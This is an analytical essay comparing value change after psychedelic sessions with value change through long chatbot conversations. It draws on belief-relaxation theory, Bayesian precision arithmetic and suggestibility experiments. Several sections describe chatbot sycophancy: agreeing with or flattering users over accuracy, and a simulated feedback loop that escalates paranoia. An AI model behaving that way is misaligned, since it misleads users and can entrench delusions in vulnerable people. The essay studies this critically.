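# Psychedelic transformation as an analogy for deep value change through AI interaction

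## What is being compared, and what the analogy would have to show

Classic psychedelics are drugs, such as psilocybin and LSD, that change perception, emotion and thought for some hours. Some people who take them come away caring about different things, and are glad of the change. Long conversation with an AI system such as ChatGPT may also change what a person believes and cares about. Since 2025 a few writers have argued by analogy between the two, applying what people know, or think they know, about psychedelic change to change through AI.

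Two invented people illustrate the comparison. Helen, an accountant in her forties, joins a psilocybin trial for depression and has one session, lasting most of a day, with two therapists in the room. Before the session, she put her career ahead of nearly everything. In the months afterwards, she cuts her hours, gets back in touch with a brother she had avoided for years, and stops minding when colleagues overtake her. A year later, she says she prefers her new priorities and would not go back.

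Martin talks to a chatbot most evenings for a year, at first about problems at work and later about his father and his marriage. He takes no drug, and no single conversation stands out. By the end of the year he too works less, sees more of his family, and approves of the change.

Suppose that Helen and Martin now have the same priorities in the same order, and that both are happy with the result. This resemblance is not enough to show that nothing went wrong with Martin if Helen's therapists did nothing wrong. It is also not enough to show that Martin must have been under the influence of something like a drug because Helen was under the influence of one.

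### The drug session and the chatbot

*The Relationship Between Psychedelic Use and Positive Adult Development in Emerging Adulthood*, a 2025 review, defines the classic psychedelics (psilocybin, LSD, DMT and mescaline) as drugs that strongly activate the serotonin 2A receptor in the brain. Their effects vary with the dose and include awe, confusion, heightened emotion, mystical-type experiences and "ego dissolution", a weakening of the sense of being a separate self. The body converts psilocybin into psilocin, which acts on the receptor. Other serotonin receptors also contribute, according to Rucker, Mantingh and colleagues (2026) in *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting*. Their trial in England's National Health Service randomly assigned 60 patients to a single 25-milligram dose of psilocybin or a placebo. Both groups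 had preparation, support on the day, and integration, the period afterwards in which a person makes sense of the session and decides what to keep.

*Psilocybin-assisted Existential, Attachment and RelationaL (PEARL) therapy for patients with advanced cancer*, a 2025 trial protocol, gives a timetable for such a session. The patient has a 90-minute preparatory meeting a week before. At the session, the patient swallows a capsule and spends six to eight hours with two therapists, with eye shades and music to turn attention inward. The therapists are the facilitators here, a word that also covers guides and ritual leaders outside medicine. They offer little direction during the session and step in when the patient needs them. But the next day they talk with the patient about what matters in life, in another 90-minute meeting whose set topics include relationships, sources of meaning and purpose,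 and the patient's attitude to the future and to death.

Helen took psilocybin in a supervised session, but most psychedelic use happens outside research and medicine, as the 2025 review notes, and the drugs remain illegal in most countries. In late November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had still not approved a classic psychedelic, though two developers, Compass Pathways and the nonprofit Usona Institute, were competing to be first, as Parrish (2026) reported in *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?* The supervised session is still the natural comparison because researchers have measured most carefully in that setting and its safeguards are explicit.

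A chatbot's makers first train a language model on a very large body of human writing, so that it learns to continue a text plausibly. In the next stage, post-training, people or other AI models rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) point out in *Playing with the dials of belief* that raters often reward an agreeable answer even when it is not strictly correct. This is one source of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

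The company also decides how much the chatbot remembers from earlier conversations, how warm it sounds, how readily it agrees and how far it fits its answers to the particular user. It can change most of these interaction settings centrally and quickly. Morrin and colleagues treat the chatbot's statements to the user as testimony, meaning things a speaker says that a listener may take as information about the world. Martin opens the chatbot whenever he likes and for as long as he likes. Nobody prepares him beforehand or meets him the next day to ask what he made of it.

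### Beliefs, judgements and values

Martin might come to believe that his employer pays him less than it pays his colleagues, which is a factual belief. He might also decide that his employer treated one colleague unfairly, which is a moral judgement about a particular case. A value is more general than either. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes values as goals that hold across situations and whose importance is relative to that of other values. Most people care about both getting ahead and their families, for example, and what they do when the two conflict depends a good deal on which they put first.

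We cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these has changed. If Martin learns that his father is ill and starts visiting him every week, the new fact may explain the visits without any change in his values, whereas Helen learned no new fact about her brother.

Value change here means a lasting change in what a person cares about or treats as a guide to action, so duration matters too. A person's overall ordering of values usually shifts over years, whereas context easily shifts the priorities active during a single decision. Rahman and colleagues gave 200 US adults dilemmas to advise on, and some of them first discussed the dilemma with a chatbot for up to ten minutes. The chat moved their reported priorities towards their own interests, but the effect had mostly faded by the next task. This was a real influence, but it was too brief to count as value change.

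Non-evidential change is the part of a shift in belief or value that good evidence and argument do not explain. Mood, trust, repetition or a drug may explain it. This part is hard to isolate for values, because there is no agreed account of what would count as evidence that family matters more than work. It helps to ask whether the same considerations would have moved Martin as far if he had read them on paper. Rahman and colleagues had a control group of roughly this kind, who read fixed AI-written considerations and could not reply, and the people who chatted moved further. The gap between the groups is only a rough measure of non-evidential change, since a live conversation may also turn up good reasons that the fixed text leaves out. Non-evidential change is not always bad. People come to love places and children without any argument, for example.

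Receptivity is how easily a person's beliefs or values can change at a given time, and it is separate from the direction of the change. A drug might make Helen more receptive without favouring any particular value, and the direction could then come from the therapists, the music or her own history. A chatbot might push Martin in a particular direction without making him more receptive.

Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a value they now hold or of the way they came to hold it. A person can approve of one without the other. Martin could be glad of his new priorities but object to their origin if he found out that the company had tuned the chatbot to agree with him so that he would keep coming back. Another difficulty in both cases is that the person judges the change afterwards, by the values it produced.

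### Who has drawn the comparison

The earliest published comparison considered here is Evans (2025), *What AI harm reduction can learn from psychedelic integration*. Evans noticed that when somebody suddenly takes up strange beliefs, people online tend to say that either ayahuasca (a psychedelic brew that contains DMT) or ChatGPT has "one-shotted" them. The essay is about harm reduction, and it borrows a test from the philosopher William James, which is to judge an unusual experience by its fruits, meaning whether the person's life goes better. This test covers how people live as well as what they believe, but most of the essay's striking cases are about belief, such as that of an investor who became convinced that a secret network was trying to kill him.

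Morrin and colleagues had a more clinical purpose. They wanted to explain AI-associated delusions (fixed false beliefs that appear or harden during extended conversation with an AI system) and milder shifts of conviction in people who are not ill. Their "virtual psychopharmacology" proposes that a chatbot's settings may push belief in the same direction as a drug does, without the same changes in the brain. Much of the comparison is with drugs that act on dopamine. Psychedelics play a smaller part, mainly as a parallel to settings that make a chatbot's output less predictable. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge using a simpler model of belief, although they are also concerned with wider changes in how people experience themselves and the world.

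*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, is about disorientation over what is real and whom to trust. It takes the term "ontological shock" from earlier work that includes research on psychedelic integration, where the term describes the groundlessness that can follow a radical shift in someone's picture of reality. It lists consent and blame among the concepts that AI may unsettle, but its argument is not about what people care for. Shanahan works for Alphabet and owns shares in it, and Pollak and Morrin have had grant funding from OpenAI to study psychological harms associated with AI. The shared authorship also means that the two academic papers do not support the comparison independently.

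Evidence that chatbots can entrench false beliefs does not establish that they change values, and it is even less help in judging such a change. A delusion is a mistake, at least in principle, and a clinician can often see the damage it does. Martin makes no mistake of that kind when he puts his family before his career, and his new priority can't be checked against the facts the way a belief in a secret network can. The most relevant studies measure values directly, and there are few of them. On the psychedelic side, *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analysed values separately from personality and symptoms in 89 healthy volunteers who took psilocybin or a placebo, and it describes the placebo-controlled evidence as limited.

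### When an analogy supports a conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument by analogy as one that starts from known similarities between a source and a target, and concludes that some further feature of the source probably, or at least plausibly, belongs to the target too. Here the source is the psychedelic session and the target is long conversation with an AI system.

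Good and bad arguments both fit this form. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with a chemical structure similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until then only morphine had done. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain, and it did. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives an example of a bad argument. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too. Meperidine's likeness to morphine could plausibly be what produced the pain relief, but obeying the same logical rules doesn't cause things to gather in groups.

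So counting similarities does little to show whether the analogy holds. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the shared features be causally connected, in the source, to the feature one wants to carry over, and that the target not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal condition as somewhat too strict, since a strong correlation is sometimes enough, but a claim about how values change needs something close to it.

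An analogy can support a claim about what is acceptable only if the reason behind the judgment in one case also applies in the other. In 1932, for example, the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in it. The customer had had no chance to inspect the contents. Courts later extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They refused to extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift is far more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, but the courts based their decisions on whether the reason for the duty applied.

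The comparison between Helen and Martin could be used to support several conclusions, and some may hold even if others fail. One is that long AI conversations can change values partly by non-evidential routes, which requires the two cases to share a cause. Another is that Martin's change is acceptable because Helen's is, which requires his case to have the features that make hers acceptable. A third is that the safeguards of a psychedelic session would also protect chatbot users, which requires those safeguards to work against a danger that both share. The analogy can also be used just to pick out ideas worth testing, as Morrin and colleagues intend, and this requires much less of it.

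Seven features bear on these conclusions.

| Feature | What it means | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| External influencer | Someone or something outside the person helps to set the direction of the change | It bears on who is answerable for where the person ends up |
| Non-evidential change | Part of the shift comes from mood, trust, repetition or a drug | Without it, the change is ordinary learning or persuasion |
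| Later endorsement | The person approves of the new value, or of how it came about | It is the main reason for calling the change acceptable |
| Reversibility | The person could return to the earlier values, or at least get away from the influence | Approval counts for more from someone who could have gone back |
| Scale | Many people meet the same influence, perhaps with the same bias | A push too small to notice in one life can add up across a population |
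| Optimising agent | A person, company or training process adjusts the influence towards a goal, such as approval or continued use | The adjustment may produce the endorsement as well as the change |
| Bounded session | The influence has a known beginning and end | The person gets time to reflect away from it |

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the accepted similarities between two cases the positive analogy and the accepted differences the negative analogy. Features of the target case that are still unknown are neutral. Helen and Martin both later endorse their changes, because the example stipulates it. Both were probably also subject to an outside influence, and some of the change in each was probably not based on evidence. They differ in that only the psychedelic case has a bounded session. Scale and the presence of an optimising agent also seem to be differences, although therapists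 and drug companies have aims too. Reversibility is neutral for now, since it is unclear whether either of them could go back.

Whether the similarities support the analogy depends on what caused the change in Helen. If psilocin's action on the receptor has an effect that only a drug can have, Martin's chatbot cannot reproduce it, and the causal argument fails however similar the two cases are. If the drug matters because it makes a person more receptive, then other things that increase receptivity, possibly including a year of friendly conversation, might cause a similar change.

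## Theories of how each one loosens and reshapes belief

The best-known theory of psychedelic change is REBUS, short for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics". *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019) proposed that the drugs lower people's confidence in their most general beliefs, making those beliefs easier to revise. On this theory, the receptor the drugs act on matters because of its effect on confidence, so a chatbot could still be comparable if it lowered confidence in another way. The theory is about beliefs, and it applies only indirectly to values such as putting family first.

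### Belief relaxation

REBUS builds on predictive coding, the idea that the brain continually guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects wrong guesses. The guesses form a hierarchy. Low levels deal with edges and sounds, higher ones with objects and situations, and the highest with general beliefs, such as what kind of person one is. Each level sends predictions to the level below and gets back the prediction error, the part of the signal that the prediction missed. How much an error changes a belief depends on precision, the weight the brain gives to the belief or to the incoming information. Precision is the inverse of variance, and a person experiences it roughly as confidence.

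Carhart-Harris and Friston illustrate this with a common effect of a moderate dose: the walls seem to breathe. The brain normally gives so much weight to the assumption that walls are still that small irregularities in the visual signal never reach awareness. When the assumption loses precision, the part of the visual cortex that detects motion interprets the irregularities as movement, and the person sees the wall move.

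The theory applies the same reasoning to a person's beliefs about themselves. The drug acts on serotonin 2A receptors, which are densest in the cortex, especially in its high-level regions. Many sit on deep-layer pyramidal neurons, which probably carry the brain's expectations. The drug makes these cells easier to excite and more responsive to errors arriving from below, which amounts to a loss of precision in the expectations they carry. Signals that those expectations used to suppress then travel further up the hierarchy. Most of these signals come from emotion and memory, although at lower doses the senses may contribute too. As the drug wears off, the high-level beliefs regain their precision and may settle into a different form.

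Helen, for example, might have gone into her session firmly believing that she was someone whose work came first. Whenever she felt upset about her brother, she would explain the feeling in a way that fit this belief, such as by telling herself that she was tired or had no time for him. If she held the belief less firmly, she might see the same feeling as a sign that something was wrong with how she lived.

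Carhart-Harris and Friston compare the settling to annealing, in which a metalworker heats a metal and lets it cool slowly so that its internal structure can rearrange. They also describe a person's habitual states of mind as valleys in a landscape. The drug makes the valleys shallower, so the mind moves between states more freely. Afterwards the valleys deepen again, possibly in new places.

For anyone interested in values, the theory's weak point is that it can't predict which beliefs will stay changed. Carhart-Harris and Friston argue that a session doesn't usually end in lasting delusion because a healthy person starts with stable beliefs and returns to them as the drug wears off, after about three to five hours for psilocybin. They also suggest that therapy works because the person does not return entirely as before. Both can be true, since some beliefs may return while others don't.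 One way to find out which beliefs return is to ask people how confident they are in particular beliefs of their own before a dose, during it and four weeks later, as Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025) did in *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*.

Much of Carhart-Harris and Friston's evidence in 2019 came from studies of perception. When people on LSD heard an odd tone in a series of identical ones, their brains reacted less than usual, as though they had formed a weaker expectation of the usual tone. People on psilocybin were less inclined to see an illusory triangle that the brain normally fills in. Recordings also showed that the drugs weakened the brain's alpha rhythm, which may carry expectations down the hierarchy. In one high-level region, the rhythm weakened most in people who reported the most ego dissolution. These findings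 fit the theory, but seeing an illusory triangle is very different from holding a belief about how much work should matter in one's life. Carhart-Harris and Friston acknowledge that the tone experiments do not directly concern high-level beliefs.

### Beliefs that grow stronger

Some people come out of a psychedelic session more certain of something than they have ever been. Safron, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *On the varieties of conscious experiences*, therefore replace the "relaxed" in REBUS with "altered" and propose that the drugs can strengthen some beliefs while relaxing others. One of their examples is religious or political conversion, in which the setting provides an intense experience of another way of seeing the world. That experience strengthens the beliefs it suggests, while the person's old core beliefs have become loose enough to give way. In their similar account of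 personality change, relaxed beliefs leave room for new habits, while strengthened beliefs make the person better able to see and pursue new goals. This is closer to value change than anything in REBUS.

*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, a 2021 study, found this kind of mixed pattern. It reports that people moved away from strict materialism and showed signs of growing confidence in panpsychism (the view that mind is present throughout nature) and in a strict separation of mind and matter. Firm new beliefs after a session do not refute REBUS, which also predicts that beliefs settle again. A high-level belief that gained confidence while the drug was still acting would be harder to reconcile with the theory.

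*An Integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics* (McGovern, Grimmer and colleagues, 2024) is about the feeling of sudden understanding. Psychologists can produce this feeling for a wrong answer by showing people words related to a theme and then giving them an anagram. People feel the same "aha" for a wrong solution that fits the theme as for a right one. McGovern and colleagues suggest that psychedelics make such errors more likely through a combination of the receptor's action, changes in precision, dopamine that makes an insight seem important, and changes in memory. The part about memory draws on research into familiarity, which people can feel for an idea they have never met before. An earlier version of the paper, *The power of insight*, proposes that the drugs increase both the number of insights and their precision, whether or not the insights are true.

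Carhart-Harris and Friston also ask whether psychedelic insights are trustworthy, and give a pragmatic answer. They argue that an insight may help a person by filling a gap in how they explain their life, even if it rests on something false, and that a bad model of the world will tend to be exposed when it fails in use. This is reasonable for a belief about whether a childhood event took place. But if Helen becomes convinced that her career never mattered, it is hard to say what failure would show her to be wrong.

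Belief relaxation does not favor any particular direction of change, so it also does not explain why so many people are glad of how they changed. Perhaps pleasant emotion during the session is part of the reason. If so, the emotion contributes to the change without providing evidence for the new beliefs, and a friendly conversation can also put someone in a good mood.

### Virtual psychopharmacology

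Morrin and colleagues use the same mathematics for chatbots. A user holds a prior belief with a certain precision and assigns a precision to the chatbot's testimony based on how reliable it seems. The more precise the testimony seems compared with the prior, the further the belief moves. They propose that interaction settings change these weights. The settings don't make the testimony more accurate, but they can change how it comes across. A chatbot that remembers last month's conversation seems more like a person who knows the user, and one that answers in a warm, fluent voice seems more present. Long answers may sound more reliable, while slow ones give the user time to look elsewhere.

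They then match groups of settings to groups of drugs. Warmth, agreement and continuity may act like raised dopamine, a state in which certain cues seem unusually important and personally significant, and people are more confident in interpretations that refer to themselves. Measured disagreement and open uncertainty may do the reverse, much as drugs that block a dopamine receptor can make beliefs more flexible. A quick, natural voice may keep people alert and engaged, as noradrenaline does, without favouring any particular belief.

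The parallel with psychedelics concerns how much the chatbot's output varies. At each step a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely ones. The chatbot repeats itself when variability is low and stops making sense when it is very high. Morrin and colleagues suggest that at moderate settings it may produce unusual phrases that strike the user as meaningful, loosen very firmly held beliefs, and suggest new interpretations, somewhat as a psychedelic does. They predict that experiences of insight will be most common at these settings.

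Morrin and colleagues intend all these comparisons to be about function, not the brain. They also point out that sycophancy and warmth each result from training, instructions, memory and other settings together, so neither is a single control.

The psychedelic part is the weakest, even as a claim about function. A psychedelic can make an ordinary remark seem profound by changing the listener, whereas temperature changes the remark itself. Morrin and colleagues also expect a chatbot's general manner and design to affect people more than technical settings such as temperature do on their own. So the settings most likely to matter are the ones they compare to dopamine, which may raise the precision of both the user's existing beliefs and the testimony. That is nearly the opposite of belief relaxation, and it fits cases where someone becomes surer of what they already half believed better than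 it fits a change like Martin's, in which his priorities shifted.

It is also unclear how much warmth contributes. Morrin and colleagues and *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) both cite a study in which people took more advice from a language model when they thought it was intelligent, while thinking it was conscious mattered less. A chatbot may therefore influence people mainly by seeming competent. Being right most of the time may even increase the risk of false beliefs. Morrin and colleagues describe an older computer model in which simulated agents decided rationally how far to trust an adviser. The agents were more likely to end up with false, certain and uncorrectable beliefs when the adviser was trustworthy only some of the time.

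Morrin and colleagues offer the scheme as a source of predictions, and some of these are falsifiable. Deeper memory should make conviction grow faster and lead people to consult sources that disagree less often. People taking drugs that raise dopamine should shift further under the most persuasive settings, and people on antipsychotic medication should shift more slowly. Researchers could test this by assigning settings at random. They can also increase a trait such as relationship-seeking by degrees inside the model, which is something like varying a dose. All these predictions concern what people believe, not what they care about.

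### The feedback loop

In Morrin and colleagues' basic scheme, the chatbot's testimony influences the user. Dohnány and colleagues add the user's influence on the chatbot. When a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as reasonable, because it adapts to the conversation and its training rewarded agreeable answers. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the suspicion more firmly, and the chatbot's next reply is based partly on that firmer statement. The title of Dohnány and colleagues' paper comes from *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

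They ran 300 simulated conversations to see whether the loop could arise. One copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini played a user with a given level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. After adjusting for how paranoid each side already was, a more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid next message from the user (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user's influence on the chatbot was slightly larger (0.45).

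The simulation shows that two language models can escalate each other's responses in this way. It is weak evidence about people, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, because no person took part. A real user might lose interest, talk to a friend or remember that the colleague had been on leave. The evidence is stronger for the half of the loop in which the chatbot follows the user, because a real chatbot was doing roughly what chatbots do, although the researchers had told it what manner to adopt. The paper is also not wholly independent of the drug comparison, because it shares an author, Murray Shanahan, with the paper on philosophical vertigo.

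In Martin's case, the loop would reinforce a belief milder than paranoia. He says that his job is taking over his life, the chatbot agrees and puts the point better than he did, and the next evening he starts from the chatbot's version. After some months he may feel that he has heard a lot of outside opinion in favour of working less, when most of it began with him.

### The same shift by different routes

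A small calculation shows how loosening a belief differs from trusting a source more. Suppose that Martin has a belief about his pay, on a scale where 0 means that his employer pays him fairly and 10 means gross underpayment. Somebody tells him that the answer is 10. If his uncertainty about both the belief and the testimony follows a bell curve, and the two are independent, the standard rule for combining them is:

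new mean = (prior precision × prior mean + testimony precision × testimony mean) / total precision

The precision of the new belief is the sum of the two precisions. Martin starts at 0 with a precision of 4, and on an ordinary day he gives the testimony a precision of 1. His belief moves to (4 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 5, which is 2.

| Situation | Prior precision | Testimony precision | New belief | Final precision |
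|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Prior relaxed, as under a psychedelic | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Testimony trusted more, as with a persuasive chatbot | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Forty repetitive messages of precision 0.1, wrongly counted as independent | 4 | 4 in total | 5 | 8 |

Relaxing the prior and trusting the testimony more both move Martin's belief to 5. *Consciousness in active inference* describes relaxed high-level beliefs as a higher learning rate, so new information closes more of the gap between the old belief and the evidence. Martin's learning rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 either way, so an experimenter who measured only how far his belief moved could not tell which change had occurred.

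The two cases differ in how firmly he holds the new belief. Suppose a colleague then shows him figures that point to 0, and he gives them a precision of 1. His estimate falls to about 3.3 if his prior was relaxed, but only to about 4.4 if he trusted the chatbot. An experiment comparing a drug with a chatbot would therefore need to measure confidence, or resistance to later correction, as well as the size of the change.

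Forty messages can move Martin's belief as much as one trusted message because he adds up their weights as if forty people had each looked into his pay. If every message repeats the first, the forty should have a combined precision of 0.1, and his belief should move only to about 0.24. This mistake is easy to make in the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe, because the chatbot's wording changes from one evening to the next while the source, often Martin himself, stays the same.

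If the old prior regains its precision of 4 after the drug wears off and Martin weighs everything again, his belief falls from 5 to 2, where it would have been without the drug. It stays at 5 only if it has consolidated, meaning that the new belief has replaced the old one as his starting point. Talking the belief over or acting on it in the following weeks may help it consolidate. Belief relaxation alone does not explain any lasting change, so REBUS also needs a step like consolidation.

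The theory of false insights gives a different result. Suppose the drug relaxes the precision of Martin's prior to 1 and also produces a mistaken insight that feels like testimony of precision 4. His belief goes to 8 during the session. When the old prior returns, he ends at 5 with a precision of 8, as long as he still gives the insight the same weight. The trusted chatbot left him in the same position. So the analogy is closer if McGovern and colleagues are right than if the drug only relaxes beliefs, but it then compares AI interaction to the part of psychedelic experience that people have most reason to distrust.

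A chatbot's influence doesn't wear off at a fixed time. To go back to 2, Martin has to notice that he has been giving the chatbot too much weight, and then give it less. Morrin and colleagues also raise the possibility that warmth increases the precision of prior and testimony together. If both rise fourfold from their ordinary values, Martin's belief moves only to 2, as on an ordinary day, but he holds it with a precision of 20 instead of 5, which makes him much harder to persuade.

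The calculation treats the new information as something a speaker says, whereas in REBUS most of it comes from the person's own emotions and memories. The numbers are also invented, since nobody has measured the precision of Martin's beliefs.

### Raising receptivity and supplying the content

The drug Helen took contains no ideas about careers or brothers. The latest version of the theory, in *On the meaning of "plasticity" in neuroscience and mental health research* (Carhart-Harris, Zeifman and colleagues, 2026), separates how changeable a person is from what change takes place. In their heated-metal analogy, heat makes the metal workable, but its shape depends on the force someone then applies. A psychedelic, on this view, makes people more changeable, and their surroundings and history settle the direction. They do not treat change in the brain as good in itself. Cocaine also produces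 new connections between brain cells, and someone who becomes dependent on it ends up with a narrower range of behaviour.

Carhart-Harris and colleagues propose a trial to test this. Participants would receive either 25 milligrams of psilocybin or a placebo, in either a supportive setting with music, comfortable furniture and compassionate care, or a standard medical room with trained staff for safety. If the drug only raises changeability, the setting should affect outcomes much more with psilocybin than with the placebo, and people who took psilocybin in the medical room should vary widely, with no common direction. A consistent shift in that group would suggest that the drug itself pushes people in a particular direction. The researchers mainly discuss mental health outcomes such as wellbeing, but the same design could work with a questionnaire about values.

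The care they recommend is deliberately non-directive, so the facilitator supports the patient without imposing particular meanings. Under ideal conditions, much of the content therefore comes from the patient. Ceremonial use can be very different. *Computational spirits*, a 2026 paper on encounters with spirits and other beings, accepts much of REBUS but argues that relaxed beliefs alone do not explain why people's visions follow the local culture so closely. It draws on fieldwork at a shamanic centre in the Peruvian Amazon, where social interaction seemed to shape both what people saw and how they interpreted it afterwards. People are also more suggestible on psychedelics, an effect researchers have measured with LSD, so the facilitator's ideas may have a large influence.

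A chatbot can do the jobs of both the drug and the facilitator. Its memory and manner may increase the weight that Martin gives to what it tells him, and it also produces what it tells him and adjusts it to his replies. This would be like a psychedelic session in which the facilitator talked throughout and could change the dose from minute to minute. Because one system does both jobs, safeguards aimed only at the facilitator or only at the dose have no exact counterpart in Martin's case.

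Pollak and colleagues describe a related process they call philosophical vertigo, a loosening of the ordinary criteria by which people decide what is real and what things mean. Its three components are shock at what kinds of entity exist, loss of agreement on whom to trust as a source of truth, and a feeling that everything is urgent and significant. People can reach this state by a private pathway, through their own conversations with AI, or by a public one, through news, advertising and argument about AI, even if they never use AI themselves. AI systems offer stories and personal interpretations just when people's assumptions have loosened.

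They compare this with religious practices in which people learn to experience an invisible being as real. This can take months or years, partly because believers at first have to imagine both sides of the conversation, whereas a chatbot supplies the other side immediately. On the public pathway, however, the surrounding culture loosens beliefs and the chatbot mostly contributes content, so even here one system need not do both. Philosophical vertigo is also hard to test, because Pollak and colleagues count both disorientation and a spread of confidently expressed opinions as possible symptoms.

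The two influences can also act on the same person. Morrin and colleagues suggest that in the weeks after a psychedelic session, a chatbot's output may seem unusually meaningful and a person's beliefs may shift more abruptly. If Helen had spent those weeks talking every evening to a chatbot like Martin's, the drug would have made her more receptive to new beliefs, and the chatbot would have supplied much of their content.

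### From beliefs to values

The calculation about Martin's pay works because there is a fact that the testimony can get right or wrong. There is no such fact behind Helen's ranking of her family above her work. We could still give her ranking a number and adjust it in response to other people's opinions, but precision would no longer measure how reliable anyone was. None of the models described so far provides a substitute for that measure.

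Changing people's beliefs about themselves is one way that loosening belief might change what they value. Carhart-Harris and Friston place the belief that one has a particular personality and outlook among the highest in the hierarchy. *Therapeutic benefit versus epistemic risk* (Borkel, Rojas-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) discusses the philosopher Chris Letheby's theory that psychedelic therapy works mainly by loosening rigid ideas about the self, and that new beliefs about the universe are not essential to it. If Helen stops believing that she is the kind of person who lives for her work, she may well start to live differently. But she might equally drop the belief and care about promotion just as much as before. People who admit to being more ambitious than they had thought also change a belief about themselves without changing how ambitious they are.

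Another proposal is that the influence changes a person's standards for deciding what to believe. Borkel and colleagues call these standards "epistemic criteria" and list evidence, reason, authority, revelation, faith, intuition and emotion. They suggest that a psychedelic can change which of these a person relies on most, often without the person noticing, and that the change may last and lead to further beliefs. Someone who comes to trust revelation more may accept many claims they would once have rejected. Their example of a belief based on revelation is the conviction that a divine power has revealed one's purpose in life, which is partly a belief about the world and partly a guide to action. Pollak and colleagues similarly argue that AI's effect on how people form beliefs may be more serious than its effect on any particular belief.

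This extends to values better than the arithmetic does. People use some standards to decide what matters, even if nobody agrees on the right ones. Helen may come out of her session treating the strength of a feeling as a sign of its importance, and then everything that moves her will rise in her priorities. Martin may come to regard a question about his life as settled once the chatbot has approved his answer. In both cases, a particular value can change without anyone arguing for it.

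There is little evidence for this idea yet. Borkel and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and call for instruments that could measure a person's standards before and after a session. *Alternative beliefs in psychedelic drug users* compared 180 people who had used psychedelics with 125 who had not. Users agreed more that truth is political (an average of 2.85 against 2.53). They also scored slightly lower on the need for evidence (3.77 against 3.96), but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who already distrust official truth may be more likely to take psychedelics, so the survey does not show that the drugs changed anyone's standards. It also covered only standards for facts, not how people decide what to care about.

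A change in standards should at least look different from ordinary persuasion. If the chatbot had only persuaded Martin to value his family more, his other priorities should have stayed roughly the same, though he would now give them less time. If it had changed how he decides what matters, his views should also have shifted on things they never discussed, such as what he owes to strangers or how much he cares about money.

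## Controlled experiments with psychedelics

If a psychedelic makes people more receptive, as REBUS implies, they should respond more to other people's suggestions while the drug is working. Researchers have tested this several times in placebo-controlled experiments. They have also tracked people's beliefs about the nature of reality for up to six months after a session. In 2026, a team at King's College London published placebo-controlled results on values. These results matter most for comparing Helen with Martin, but they are the hardest to interpret.

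### Suggestibility

In *LSD enhances suggestibility in healthy volunteers*, Carhart-Harris, Kaelen and colleagues (2015) gave ten people intravenous injections of a placebo in one session and 40 to 80 micrograms of LSD in another. A little over two hours into each session, the volunteers took a test called the Creative Imagination Scale. They closed their eyes while a researcher asked them to imagine a series of experiences, such as an outstretched arm growing heavy, a drink of cool water, or a hand going numb, and they rated how close each one came to the real thing. The ratings were nearly one point higher on LSD, on a five-point scale, according to *LSD boosts people's suggestibility, raising possibility of clinical uses* (Fradera, 2014), written when the paper first appeared. LSD made no clear difference in another task, in which the volunteers called up mental images in response to brief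 cues. The researchers concluded that a suggestion has to be fairly long and detailed before the drug strengthens it.

Nine of the ten volunteers were men, and all had taken psychedelics before. They all had the placebo first and LSD second, which kept any lingering effect of the LSD out of the placebo session. But this order meant that they had already practised the task before taking the drug, and that anyone who had felt nothing in the first session could guess that the second would be LSD.

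In *LSD, madness and healing*, Wießner, Falchi and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem of order by giving 24 volunteers a placebo and a low oral dose of LSD (50 micrograms) in random order, two weeks apart. The volunteers did the imagination task almost five hours after the dose, when the drug felt about half as strong as at its peak, and still gave higher ratings on LSD (p = 0.002). Practice can't explain this result, but the volunteers may have given different ratings because they knew which they had taken. They had used LSD 17 times on average, and the researchers acknowledge that blinding was difficult.

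The same group found a similar effect with a much shorter-acting drug. In *DMT, Madness, and Healing* (Wießner, Falchi-Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), 25 volunteers inhaled a full dose of DMT and, in a separate session two hours earlier or later, a hundredth of that dose. The task began half an hour after they inhaled, when the main effects had passed. The average rating was 2.20 after the full dose and 1.45 after the tiny one, but these figures cover only 15 people because so many dozed off during the task. If this result holds up, people may stay unusually open to suggestion for a while after they feel mostly normal, which is when a facilitator is likely to start talking with them about what happened.

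These experiments measure something narrower than ordinary suggestibility. *Validation of the German Version of the Creative Imagination Scale (CIS)* describes the test as measuring how far people can involve themselves in a suggested experience by choosing to imagine it. A person can vividly imagine that their arm is heavy without believing that it weighs more or changing what they value.

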